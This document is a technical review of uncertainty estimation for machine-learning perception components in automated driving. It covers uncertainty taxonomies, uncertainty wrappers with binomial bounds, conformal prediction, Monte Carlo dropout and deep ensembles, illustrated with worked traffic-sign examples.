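Suppose a model estimates the distance to a sign as 20 metres. Across the true relationships that are plausible given the training data, the distance averages 23 metres, with a variance of 4 square metres. The epistemic uncertainty is then 4 + 3² = 13 square metres. A method that captured only the variance would give 4 square metres and omit the 9 that come from the model's bias.

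Wizgall and colleagues found that most methods' estimates followed the variance more closely than the full epistemic uncertainty. Two methods that use Gaussian processes, a statistical technique for describing a range of plausible functions, came closest to the true values. The datasets were tables of numbers, so the ranking may not hold for camera images.

It may still be possible to separate the two types of uncertainty usefully, but these results make it unsafe to assume so. A team that wants its car to react differently to each type should first repeat the tests by Kahl and colleagues on its own images, using several annotators and including scenes chosen to be unfamiliar.

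### Adding what the model of the world leaves out

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) adds ontological uncertainty, which arises when the makers of a model of the world unknowingly leave out something relevant. Gansch and Adee worked at the car supplier Bosch and had presented the paper at the DATE conference in 2020.

They explain the three types with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who records where the planets appear can give only a probability for each position, which is aleatoric uncertainty. With few observations, these probabilities are inexact. This is epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as the observer records more. If a third planet then disturbs the orbits, the uncertainty is ontological, and more precise probabilities for two planets will not reduce it.

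They also show how to include this type in a safety analysis. In their example, a camera system distinguishes cars from pedestrians. The engineers assume that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are unknown. The system classifies 4.5% of cars and pedestrians as "none", compared with 70% of unknown objects.

About 11% of all objects would therefore end up as "none", and almost two thirds of these would be unknown objects. The numbers are only illustrative, because the probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9 instead of 1. Still, engineers who follow the example have to assign a probability to objects they have not thought of, instead of implicitly setting it to zero.

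Gansch and Adee distinguish four ways of dealing with uncertainty. Engineers can prevent it by restricting the application scope, remove it through analysis and field observation, tolerate it with redundant sensors, or forecast how much will remain at release. Engineers can build into a car only what they already know, so Gansch and Adee consider tolerance poorly suited to ontological uncertainty and observing cars in use more promising.

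Ontological uncertainty only partly overlaps with scope compliance. French signs lie outside the German scope but are not a case of ontological uncertainty, because engineers know they exist. An object that nobody expected on a German road is such a case, even though it may lie within a scope that includes all driving conditions. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred and suggest the degree of surprise as a rough guide.

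Some authors instead use distributional uncertainty, which arises when the input data change, as the third category. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) describes this work but treats distributional uncertainty as part of data uncertainty. An engineer who reads about three types of uncertainty therefore has to check which three the author means.

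### Longer lists of sources

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list seven factors that affect how well a car perceives its surroundings. Most of them correspond roughly to one of the practice classes:

| Factor | How to assess it | Nearest practice class |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear definition of the object | Expert review, disagreement between annotators | None |
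| Situations missing from the development data | Coverage statistics, field tests | Scope compliance |
| Situation that hides the object | Distance, occlusion, lighting | Input quality |
| Sensor properties | Sensitivity studies | Input quality |
| Labelling errors and disagreement | Comparison of annotators | None |
| What the model has learned | Confidence measures | Model fit |
| Operation that differs from training | Novelty detection | Scope compliance |

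The list is most useful for planning data collection and labelling, where the practice scheme has gaps. If one annotator counts a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and another does not, the problem is the definition. The practice scheme has no class for this problem and no suitable class for wrong labels. Czarnecki and Salay recommend also assessing four of the factors during operation: the situation, the sensor, the model and the difference from training.

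Gruber and colleagues focus on how data are produced. They discuss missing variables, measurement errors, missing data and changes in the world after training, and relate them to total survey error, a framework that statisticians use to trace errors in surveys. They argue that these sources of uncertainty do not always divide neatly into aleatoric and epistemic.

They also object to the common view that the choice of model type is unimportant if the network is flexible enough. That view assumes that every relevant input is available and measured without error, which isn't true when a camera has a dirty lens. Their account is particularly useful to someone judging a dataset that another organisation collected.

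Measurement scientists start from their existing international reference, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which covers numerical quantities but not class names such as "stop" or "yield". In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose extending it to classification. They list five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data, inputs that do not determine the class, the choice of model, its parameters, and measurement errors in new inputs.

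Four of these five belong mainly to model fit, and the fifth belongs to input quality. None corresponds to scope compliance, although the paper mentions poor coverage of the training data as a cause of uncertain parameters. The framework therefore offers a more detailed view of model fit but little help with use outside the intended scope, such as when a car has crossed into France.

Its strength is passing uncertainty on to further calculations. A classifier outputs a probability for every class, and the next calculation uses all of them. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier assigns 96% to "stop" and 4% to "yield", and the risk of braking too late is 1% for a stop sign and 10% for a yield sign. The overall risk is then 0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%.

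Separating the five sources is harder. In a case study, Bilson and colleagues classified land cover from satellite data using a relatively simple statistical model that explicitly represents four of the sources. To detect an irregular heartbeat, they used a neural network with an uncertainty method that captured the effects of data and model but did not represent the sources individually.

### DIN SPEC 92005

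In March 2024, the German standards organisation DIN published DIN SPEC 92005, a specification on uncertainty in machine learning. A consortium developed and approved it (AI Standards Hub, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute where Kläs works, traces the specification's classification of uncertainty sources to the 2018 paper by Kläs and Vollmer.

According to its table of contents, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers the rival schemes in different parts of the specification. The main part contains an ontology (a set of defined terms and the relations between them, unrelated to ontological uncertainty), followed by a section on the sources of uncertainty with a diagram of sources and layers. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty appear in Annex A, which is informative, meaning it provides background but sets no requirements.

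The chapter on requirements and recommendations has twelve headings, including "sources", "factors", situation awareness, statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence and system integration. None mentions aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. A team that documents its work by source will therefore find it easier to relate its records to the specification than one that uses only those two types.

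Another annex applies the specification to a landing drone and a traffic sign recogniser. The sign example uses an uncertainty wrapper, a separate model that wraps an existing component and estimates its uncertainty. DIN also references the measurement guide that Bilson and colleagues want to extend.

The specification gives the practice classes some official standing, but it is not an independent endorsement. Fraunhofer IESE reports that Kläs was deputy chairman of the project, and he admits to being "somewhat biased" in recommending the result.

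### How "practice-driven" is the scheme?

Kläs and Vollmer call their classification practice-driven because each class corresponds to an activity in development or testing. Their 2018 position paper gives a single example, the traffic sign recogniser. They did not interview engineers or test whether different people would classify the same cases the same way, though they announced that case studies would follow.

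Later applications came mostly from the same group of researchers. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, for example, comes from Kläs's institute, Fraunhofer IESE. The institute lists twelve of its publications on uncertainty from 2018 to 2023, and Kläs is an author of all of them. Gansch co-wrote one, so there was at least some exchange with industry.

No published survey or interview study seems to cover how engineers sort uncertainty in machine learning components. The available evidence is indirect and suggests that the older terms, epistemic and aleatoric, are more widely used. IABG, a German engineering company, describes this division as a common approach. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also uses it and classes both a pedestrian who unexpectedly appears in the lane and a brake failure as aleatoric.

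Such texts show which words engineers use in publications, but not how they sort problems in daily work. The practice classes match tasks that a development team has to perform anyway, which is a good reason to try them. It is unknown whether they lead to better decisions or more consistent sorting than the alternatives. A simple experiment would be to give engineers the same 30 error cases, have half of the engineers use each scheme, and compare how often engineers using the same scheme agree.

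### Which scheme for which decision

| Decision | Most useful classification |
|---|---|
| May the car use this output? | Model fit, input quality and scope compliance |
| Would more training data help, or does the car need another sensor? | Aleatoric and epistemic |
| What hazards might the safety analysis have missed? | The version with ontological uncertainty |
| What should the instructions for data collection and labelling cover? | The seven factors by Czarnecki and Salay |
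| Is another organisation's dataset good enough? | The statistical account by Gruber and colleagues |
| How should class probabilities enter a further measurement? | The framework by Bilson and colleagues |

An estimate of total uncertainty is a sensible starting point for deciding whether to accept an output, because both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can cause errors. Kahl and colleagues found that total uncertainty was consistently better than average at identifying failed segmentations among familiar images. However, epistemic estimates did better on the lung scans and aleatoric estimates did better on the street scenes, so a team should compare all three on its own data.

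The evidence for using epistemic uncertainty to choose which images to label next is mixed. Gruber and colleagues cite research in which it improved a model more than random choice did. Kahl and colleagues found that epistemic estimates usually worked better than total uncertainty, but on two of three tasks the methods barely improved on random choice.

A team can combine two classifications by sorting errors into practice classes and recording, for each condition, whether retraining reduced the error rate. It doesn't have to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for every image. If the invented recogniser still misreads 3.6% of foggy signs after the team doubles the number of foggy training images, the team should consider another sensor or a narrower scope before collecting more.

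## Measuring each class of uncertainty around an existing model

A car that has to accept or reject a stop-sign report needs an uncertainty estimate for the current image. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes building this estimate from the three practice classes. Its uncertainty wrapper estimates a component's uncertainty from input quality and scope information. The wrapper treats the component as a black box, so a car maker can wrap a supplier's recogniser without access to its code. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project in which the institute did this with IAV, an automotive engineering company.

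The alternative is an estimator inside the neural network. Gerber and colleagues prefer the wrapper because engineers can read it and because its estimates rest on a statistical guarantee. It has four parts:

| Part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality model | Measure the factors that affect input quality | Rain sensor, or a network trained to detect rain |
| Quality impact model | Turn these factors into an upper limit on the error rate | Decision tree |
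| Scope model | Measure the factors that define the application scope | Satellite position |
| Scope compliance model | Estimate the probability that the input is within the scope | Comparison with the German border |

No separate component measures model fit uncertainty. The quality impact model counts all errors within the scope, including those on perfect images, so its error rates already include this uncertainty.

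### Choosing quality factors

The team must first define what counts as an error. Groß and colleagues counted every sign the recogniser misclassified. In pedestrian detection, Gerber and colleagues accepted a detection if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least a quarter of the area they cover together. A stricter threshold would have produced higher uncertainties for the same detector.

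The team then looks for factors the car can measure that could change the error rate. Some, like image resolution, never reach the recogniser or get lost inside it. Recognisers commonly work with images of one fixed size, such as the 32 by 32 pixels in Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024). If the software rescales every sign to that size, a distant sign 15 pixels wide and a near one 150 pixels wide enter the network with the same dimensions. The wrapper can record the original width before rescaling. It can also use a rain sensor, the time of day or the temperature, none of which the recogniser receives.

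A missing factor can make the estimates dangerously low. Suppose that 200 of the 9,000 clear images in the invented test set show signs against a low sun:

| Clear images | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Other light | 8,800 | 8 | 0.09% |
| All | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% |

A wrapper without a factor for the sun's position would assign the same low uncertainty to all 9,000. That value is correct on average, but the model would make far more errors than the wrapper predicts for someone who drives west every evening.

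No statistical test can prove that a list of factors is complete, but *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) offers a systematic way to draw one up. The method identifies critical operating conditions through hazard analysis and fault trees, which trace a dangerous failure back to its possible causes. It then combines these conditions with data and model uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. During operation, the network uses current observations to estimate the expected performance and its variance. The case study is object detection for automated valet parking. The method still depends on safety engineers thinking of the right conditions, so a team should also examine the errors in each group for common features.

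### Splitting the data with a decision tree

The quality impact model is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits such as "visibility below 100 metres". Each split divides the images into two groups whose error rates differ as much as possible. Groß and colleagues allowed up to eight splits in a row, which gives at most 256 final groups, called leaves.

Building and testing the tree takes three datasets: training data to determine the splits, calibration data to calculate the error rate for each leaf, and test data to evaluate the resulting estimates.

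Calibration requires data that was not used for training. The algorithm searches many possible splits of the training data for groups with unusually low or high error rates, and it will find some that are unusual only by chance. Those groups will have ordinary error rates on fresh data.

The training data may overrepresent rare conditions such as fog, because the algorithm needs enough examples to find a useful split, but the calibration data have to represent the application scope. Gerber and colleagues therefore varied the weather evenly in their simulated training data and drew the weather for calibration and testing from ten years of observations. They also kept all images from the same simulated drive in one set, since near-identical images in different sets would have made the test too easy.

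### The binomial bound

The error rate in a leaf could be low by luck, especially if the leaf holds few images. The wrapper therefore replaces it with an upper confidence limit. Suppose a leaf contains n independent calibration images, and the recogniser gets k of them wrong. The 95% upper limit u is the error rate at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only 5%:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × uⁱ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

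C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. If there are no errors, only the term for i = 0 remains:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no errors, the limit is about 0.30% for 1,000 images and 2.95% for 100. When there are errors, software has to solve the equation. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson limit. *Annex 1*, a European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) document on sampling error, explains how to compute this kind of interval from the inverse of the incomplete beta function.

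If the invented test set served as calibration data for a tree with two leaves, the wrapper would use the values in the last column:

| Leaf | Images | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 0.30% |
| Foggy | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% | 4.7% |

More splits make the images in each leaf more alike, but leave fewer of them. Suppose the team splits off 50 foggy images taken through a dirty lens, and the recogniser reads all of them correctly. The upper limit for this leaf is still 5.8%, higher than for fog in general. To avoid such leaves, Groß and colleagues merged those with fewer than 200 calibration images into larger ones.

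The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. In a tree with 20 leaves and a level of 95%, about one leaf could have a true error rate above its limit. The published studies used stricter levels, which require more data:

| Confidence level | Error-free images needed for a limit of 1% | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 299 | (invented example) |
| 99% | 459 | Medical application |
| 99.9% | 688 | Image sequences |
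| 99.99% | 917 | Pedestrian detection |

At 99.9% confidence, a leaf with the minimum of 200 images can't have a limit below 3.4%, even with no errors. The lowest limit that Groß and colleagues obtained, 0.72%, would take at least about 950 error-free images by this formula. Safety engineers often want much lower values. A limit of 0.01% at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 independent, error-free images for every leaf in which the car is supposed to rely on the recogniser.

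### Combining the bound with the scope probability

The limit for a leaf holds only within the application scope. Let p be the probability that the current input is inside it. The probability that the output is correct is then:

P(correct) = P(correct, if inside) × p + P(correct, if outside) × (1 − p)

The leaf provides a value for the first product, since P(correct, if inside) is at least 1 − u. The second product is unknown, so Kläs and Sembach make the usual worst-case assumption that outputs outside the scope are never correct. The second product is then zero, and the rule follows:

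uncertainty ≤ 1 − (1 − u) × p

With a leaf limit of 0.30% and a scope probability of 99%, the uncertainty is at most 1 − 0.997 × 0.99, or about 1.3%. When both risks are small, the bound is almost exactly their sum.

With an uncertainty limit of 1%, the car would then use its fallback for every sign, clear or foggy. The scope probability has to reach about 99.3% before the clear images meet this limit. At 99.9%, their uncertainty is 0.40%.

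The rule is conservative about what happens outside the scope, but it does not protect against an overestimated scope probability. If the car uses a scope probability of 99% when the true value is 95%, the stated uncertainty is 1.3% while the worst case is 5.3%.

If u and p are both 95% confidence limits, the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. A team that wants 95% confidence that both hold can use 97.5% for each, which raises the limit for 1,000 error-free images from 0.30% to 0.37%.

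### Where the scope probability comes from

The scope compliance model can check fixed boundaries, such as the national border, or compute how similar the current data are to the development data. A border check can't detect a new type of sign or a road layout that nobody photographed.

The published studies provide hardly any evidence on the wrapper's scope model. Groß and colleagues omitted it because all their data lay within the scope, and *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* omits it for the same reason. That study used blood samples from 100 healthy donors. Doctors use measurements from such samples to look for immune disorders, so a sick patient's blood may well differ from everything in the calibration data. The researchers suggest age, sex and the usual range of the measured values as possible scope factors.

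*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) takes the similarity approach. It builds on SafeML, which collects a batch of inputs during operation and measures the statistical distance between their distribution and that of the training data. The original SafeML workflow gave no guidance on how many inputs to collect or how large a distance is acceptable.

Fraunhofer IESE demonstrated the newer method on the German traffic sign benchmark. The developers made 1,500 batches of 50 images, many of them spoiled with artificial effects such as blur or fog. For each batch they measured the distance from the training data and the recogniser's error rate, then fitted a curve that predicts the error rate from the distance. During operation, the value on the curve serves as the scope compliance uncertainty. They tried it on ten batches from each of four image collections:

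| Task | Familiar images | Values | Unfamiliar images | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | German sign benchmark | 0 to 0.11 | House numbers | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Person detection | COCO, a general image collection | 0.01 to 0.15 | Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes | 0.43 to 0.47 |

The method separated the collections without any overlap, but house numbers are an easy test, and French signs would be a more realistic one. The values are predicted error rates learned from blurred and foggy signs, not probabilities of being outside the scope. A wrapper that already has a leaf for fog would therefore count the same risk twice.

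The similarity measure would also cause false alarms. Two of the ten batches of familiar signs had values of 0.09 and 0.11. If the car used 0.11 as the probability of being outside the scope, its uncertainty for a clear image would be over 11%, and it would switch to its fallback even on an ordinary German road. Since the method needs a batch of images, 50 in this demonstration, it also reacts too slowly to catch a single strange sign. For now, the measure is more useful as an additional alarm than as a probability in the combination rule.

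### The Brier score

Most studies of the wrapper judge it by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated uncertainty and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). Lower is better. The score has three components:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the component's error rate. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate risky from safe cases. The wrapper studies report variance minus resolution as "unspecificity", so that lower values are better for every reported measure. Unreliability measures how far the stated uncertainties differ from the observed error rates. Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from stating too little uncertainty.

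In the invented test set, an estimator that assigns an uncertainty of 0.54% to every image has a Brier score of 0.00537. One that assigns 0.2% to clear images and 3.6% to foggy ones scores 0.00527. This is only a 2% improvement, even though the second estimator lets the car avoid two thirds of the errors. When errors are rare, a small difference in the Brier score can matter a great deal. Overconfidence is also worth measuring separately.

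The wrapper's developers first used the score on pedestrian detection in 2020, to examine how the scope definition, grouping, calibration and confidence limits affect the estimates. A later study, also on pedestrian detection, covered a known weakness of the wrapper, the sharp boundaries between leaves.

### Hard boundaries between groups

If a tree splits at a distance of 15 metres, the estimated uncertainty can be much lower for a pedestrian at 14.9 metres than for one at 15.1 metres. Both estimates may be statistically sound, since each is correct on average for its leaf, but a small error in the measured distance can then determine whether the car brakes.

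Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to soften these boundaries. A random forest averages many different trees. A fuzzy tree assigns each case partly to neighbouring groups, so a pedestrian halfway between "near" and "middle" gets the average of the two uncertainties. A soft tree does something similar, using a smooth curve at each split. The other two methods average several fuzzy trees or several soft trees.

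They simulated an urban environment and applied YOLOv3, a widely used object detector. The training set had about 1.2 million cases, and the calibration and test sets about 400,000 each. The variance of 0.203 implies that the detector failed in about 28% of the test cases, so this was a far weaker component than a sign recogniser. The results for the single trees and the random forest were:

| Approach | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
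|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.00001 | 0.162 | 0.107 |

The plain decision tree reduced the Brier score by 40% compared with a constant estimate. Only the random forest did better, by about 2%. Gerber and colleagues conclude that softer boundaries are a trade-off, because they came with much higher unreliability and overconfidence.

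The last three columns may exaggerate this drawback. To measure unreliability, an analyst compares each stated uncertainty with the error rate among the cases that share it. A decision tree has only a few leaves, so many cases share each value, but a soft tree gives almost every case its own value. The error rate of a single case is either 0% or 100%, so unspecificity drops to almost zero and nearly the whole Brier score counts as unreliability, however well calibrated the estimator is. The soft tree's values fit this pattern. Gerber and colleagues do not mention grouping similar values first, so their figures are weak evidence that softening makes a wrapper overconfident.

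A better reason to keep the plain tree in a safety function is that the binomial bound assumes each calibration case belongs to exactly one group, which is not true of a fuzzy or soft tree. Softer trees are also harder to check by hand, because one fuzzy tree with eight levels can spread a single case over as many as 256 leaves.

Fuzzy methods are still an appealing way to explain why a component is unreliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a learned fuzzy monitor to supervise a perception component during operation. The evaluation counts both the errors the monitor misses and its unnecessary interventions, which make the component less available.

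### Which factors helped in the medical application

The medical study tested the wrapper on flow cytometry, in which an instrument sends blood cells past a laser one at a time and measures the light from each. Experts normally sort the cells by hand using plots of these measurements. The researchers instead trained four small neural networks, each to identify one cell type. They randomly assigned the 100 donors to training (33), calibration (33) and testing (34), with around 65,000 cells or more from each donor.

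All versions of the wrapper used the light measurements as quality factors. Some added the density of similar cells in the sample, the agreement among the network's outputs within a cluster of cells, or the rank of each measurement within the sample. The researchers also tried adding the network's own output, because the network's error rate may differ between "yes" and "no" outputs.

Including the output generally improved the estimates. For B cells, where the network was already very accurate, the additional factors did not help. For natural killer cells, which were harder to classify, combining density and cluster agreement lowered the Brier score from 0.0051 to between 0.0043 and 0.0044. Adding the ranks instead raised it to 0.0059, so an irrelevant factor can make the estimates worse.

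Building separate trees for "yes" and "no" outputs gave the lowest Brier score, 0.00429, but was not the safest choice. Its overconfidence was 0.00024, compared with 0.00010 for a single tree using the same factors, which had a slightly worse Brier score of 0.00438.

The wrapper can also give a range for the share of each cell type. Suppose the network classifies 200 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, with an uncertainty of 1% each, and the other 800 as other types, with an uncertainty of 0.5% each. At the lower end, 1% of the 200 are not lymphocytes, which leaves 198. At the upper end, all 200 are lymphocytes and so are 0.5% of the other 800, which makes 204. The range for lymphocytes is therefore 19.8% to 20.4%.

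Wide ranges drew attention to suspicious samples. In one, the network was right and the manual sorting was less accurate. In another, two cell types overlapped in the measurements, so the laboratory would have needed a new blood sample or different markers. In a third, the network was wrong. An expert who looked at the uncertain cells on a plot could tell these cases apart and choose a response, which would not have been possible with only a single error rate for the network.

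### Dependent samples

In the third sample, the range was too narrow to include the true share. The binomial bound requires the calibration cells to be independent, and the researchers suspect they were not. The calibration set held 2.3 million cells, but they came from only 33 people.

Images of traffic signs have the same problem. Suppose a leaf contains 1,000 images, ten of each of 100 signs, and the recogniser makes no errors on them. If errors on the same sign were independent, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.30%. If the recogniser always read all ten images of a sign correctly or all ten wrongly, there would be only 100 independent cases and the limit would be 2.95%. The right value lies between the two. A cautious team can calibrate with one randomly chosen image per sign.

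Groß and colleagues encountered this dependence when they had the recogniser vote over successive images of the same sign. The recogniser was wrong on 7.89% of single images, and the majority vote after ten images was wrong in 3.69% of cases.

If the errors were independent, a designer could multiply the uncertainties. Ten images with an uncertainty of 7.89% each would then give a combined uncertainty of about one in 100 billion. The actual error rate was much higher because causes such as dirt on the lens persist from one image to the next as the car approaches the sign.

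The study compared this multiplication with other ways of estimating the uncertainty of the vote:

| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper for the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |
| Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
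| Wrapper with sequence factors | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties gave a better Brier score than using the highest uncertainty so far, but it was by far the most overconfident method. A team that looked only at the Brier score would have preferred the more dangerous of the two. Using the highest value is safe but so pessimistic that the car gains little from additional images.

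The last row shows the researchers' extension of the wrapper. It adds four factors to the tree: the share of outputs that agree with the current vote, the number of images so far, the number of different outputs, and the summed certainty of the agreeing outputs. The share and the summed certainty alone were enough for the best score. Compared with the ordinary wrapper on single images, the extension almost doubled the proportion of cases with the lowest available uncertainty and cut that uncertainty by more than half.

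The absence of overconfidence is encouraging, especially as the test signs did not appear in the calibration data. But the calibration set consisted of 392 recorded sequences, each copied 28 times with different artificial weather, and the description of the calibration includes no correction for dependence between images. The same generator also produced the artificial weather for both calibration and testing, so a test on real foggy and rainy drives would be more demanding.

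### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is another method that can be applied to an existing model. It returns a set of possible answers instead of attaching an uncertainty to one output, and it offers a statistical guarantee that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

*PUNCC*, a paper on a software library for the method, summarises the procedure. The team chooses a score for how badly an answer fits an input and computes it for the true answers in a calibration set. It then sets a threshold at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of these scores, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the allowed error rate. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer with a score at or below the threshold.

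For a sign recogniser, the score could be 1 minus the confidence that the network assigns to a sign. With 99 calibration images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If this is 0.7, the set contains every sign with a confidence of at least 30%. If the network sees the faded sign and assigns 55% to a limit of 30 and 40% to a limit of 80, the set contains both, and the car can drive at the lower speed. For a sharp stop sign with a confidence of 99%, the set contains only "stop".

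The guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case does not depend on their order. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on estimating epistemic uncertainty in neural networks, warns that the guarantee may fail when the distribution of the inputs changes. Crossing into France would be such a change, so conformal prediction needs a scope check just as the wrapper does.

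The guarantee also holds only on average over all inputs. If a tenth of the images are foggy, coverage can be 97% on clear images and 77% on foggy ones and still average 95%. The overall error rate was unsuitable for a safety decision for the same reason.

Small calibration sets add another risk because the coverage guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With 99 images, about one team in 20 would get true coverage below 91% instead of the intended 95%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for surrogate models, which approximate complex problems in science and engineering. If data are too scarce to set some aside for calibration, *PUNCC* suggests jackknife+, which reuses the training data but requires training several models.

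*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) compared the two methods with each other and with an estimator inside the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainties for single outputs, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. Combining the two methods gave the best prediction sets, which adapted better to the difficulty of the input and had better coverage under specific conditions, where the ordinary guarantee is weak. The institute that developed the wrapper made the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable.

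The choice between the wrapper's single value and a prediction set depends on what the surrounding system can do with the result. A system that must accept or reject one reading of a sign needs the single value, while one that can respond safely to several possible readings at once may be able to avoid the fallback by using a prediction set.

### From single outputs to sequences of actions

Both methods deal with the output for the current input, but a car makes a series of decisions whose risks accumulate. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) extends confidence limits to this problem using a shield, which is software that blocks proposed actions that could violate a safety requirement.

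They assume that engineers know how the system moves but must estimate how often perception goes wrong from limited labelled data. They use these data to compute confidence intervals for the probability of each perception outcome, such as reporting "clear road" when there is an obstacle. During operation, the shield tracks every probability distribution over the system's true state that fits both the intervals and the observations so far. It permits an action only if the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps is high enough under all of these distributions.

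In four case studies, the shield and its variants made the system safer than existing methods did. The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. A missing factor such as low sun, or a calibration set with many images of few signs, would therefore undermine the shield as it does a wrapper.

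## Choosing an uncertainty estimator inside the neural network

A team that develops its own traffic sign recogniser can also build the uncertainty estimator into the neural network, which wrappers and conformal prediction leave unchanged. Henne and colleagues compared five such estimators: the softmax score, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential deep learning. Their outputs all look like confidence values but mean different things, and some estimators take up to 100 times as much computation as others.

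### Softmax score

The softmax function calculates the value for class k from the network's raw class scores z:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The largest softmax output serves as the confidence. If a recogniser for three signs gives an image scores of 5 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry", its confidence in "stop" is 94%. Doubling all three scores raises it to 99.7%, because softmax exponentiates the scores, which magnifies the differences between them.

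If every score instead drops by 6, the confidence stays at 94%, because it depends only on the differences between scores. A billboard that barely resembles any sign, but resembles "stop" slightly more than the others, can therefore get the same confidence as a perfect stop sign.

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) demonstrates the problem by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. The network classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with high softmax values for both wrong answers.

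Temperature scaling is a correction that takes little computation. The team divides all raw scores by a constant fitted on data held back from training. With a constant of 2, the 94% in the example becomes 74%, and the predicted sign stays the same. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) recommends this as a strong baseline but warns that the corrected network can still give wrong predictions high confidence when conditions change.

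Softmax needs one network and one pass per image. Its value scores a class relative to the other known classes. The team can treat that value as the probability of being correct only after checking its calibration.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units so that the units depend less on one another. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this in operation. The car runs the same image through the network n times, with different units missing each time, and averages the softmax outputs:

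p̄ = (1/n) × Σᵢ pᵢ

The spread of the outputs is also informative. If four passes give "stop" 99%, 97%, 60% and 92%, the average is 87% and the standard deviation is 16 percentage points. Four passes of 87% each have the same average but no spread, so a system that uses only the average can't distinguish the two cases.

In theory, Monte Carlo dropout approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the approximation stays close to one trained solution and tends to understate epistemic uncertainty. The spread of its predictions also depends on the dropout rate, which developers usually choose for reasons other than estimating uncertainty.

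The method needs only one network but many passes through it. Henne and colleagues got good results with 10 to 20 passes and slightly better ones with up to 100. In a larger network, the outputs hardly varied between passes, so running such a network 100 times provides almost no more information than running it once. The larger network may have learned many redundant paths to the same answer.

### Deep ensembles

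For a deep ensemble, developers train several networks with the same structure on the same data, starting from different random weights. The car runs each image through all of them and averages the outputs, as in Monte Carlo dropout. Training usually leads the networks to different solutions, so their outputs can differ more than those from versions of a single network.

For numerical outputs, each network predicts a mean and a variance, and the ensemble combines them as follows:

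total variance = average of the variances + variance of the means

Suppose three networks estimate the distance to a sign as 20, 22 and 24 metres, each with a variance of 4 square metres. The average variance, 4, estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the three distance estimates, about 2.7, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

Ensembles commonly use five networks. Henne and colleagues saw a slight improvement with seven and none beyond that. Training time, memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of networks. The ensemble's averaged value is still a softmax confidence, so it also needs a calibration check.

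### Learned confidence

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) trains a network to output its confidence directly. This is difficult because training images have labels for the sign but not for the right level of confidence. DeVries and Taylor compare their solution to an exam in which students can give up some points for hints. A student who takes many hints on a question was probably unsure of the answer.

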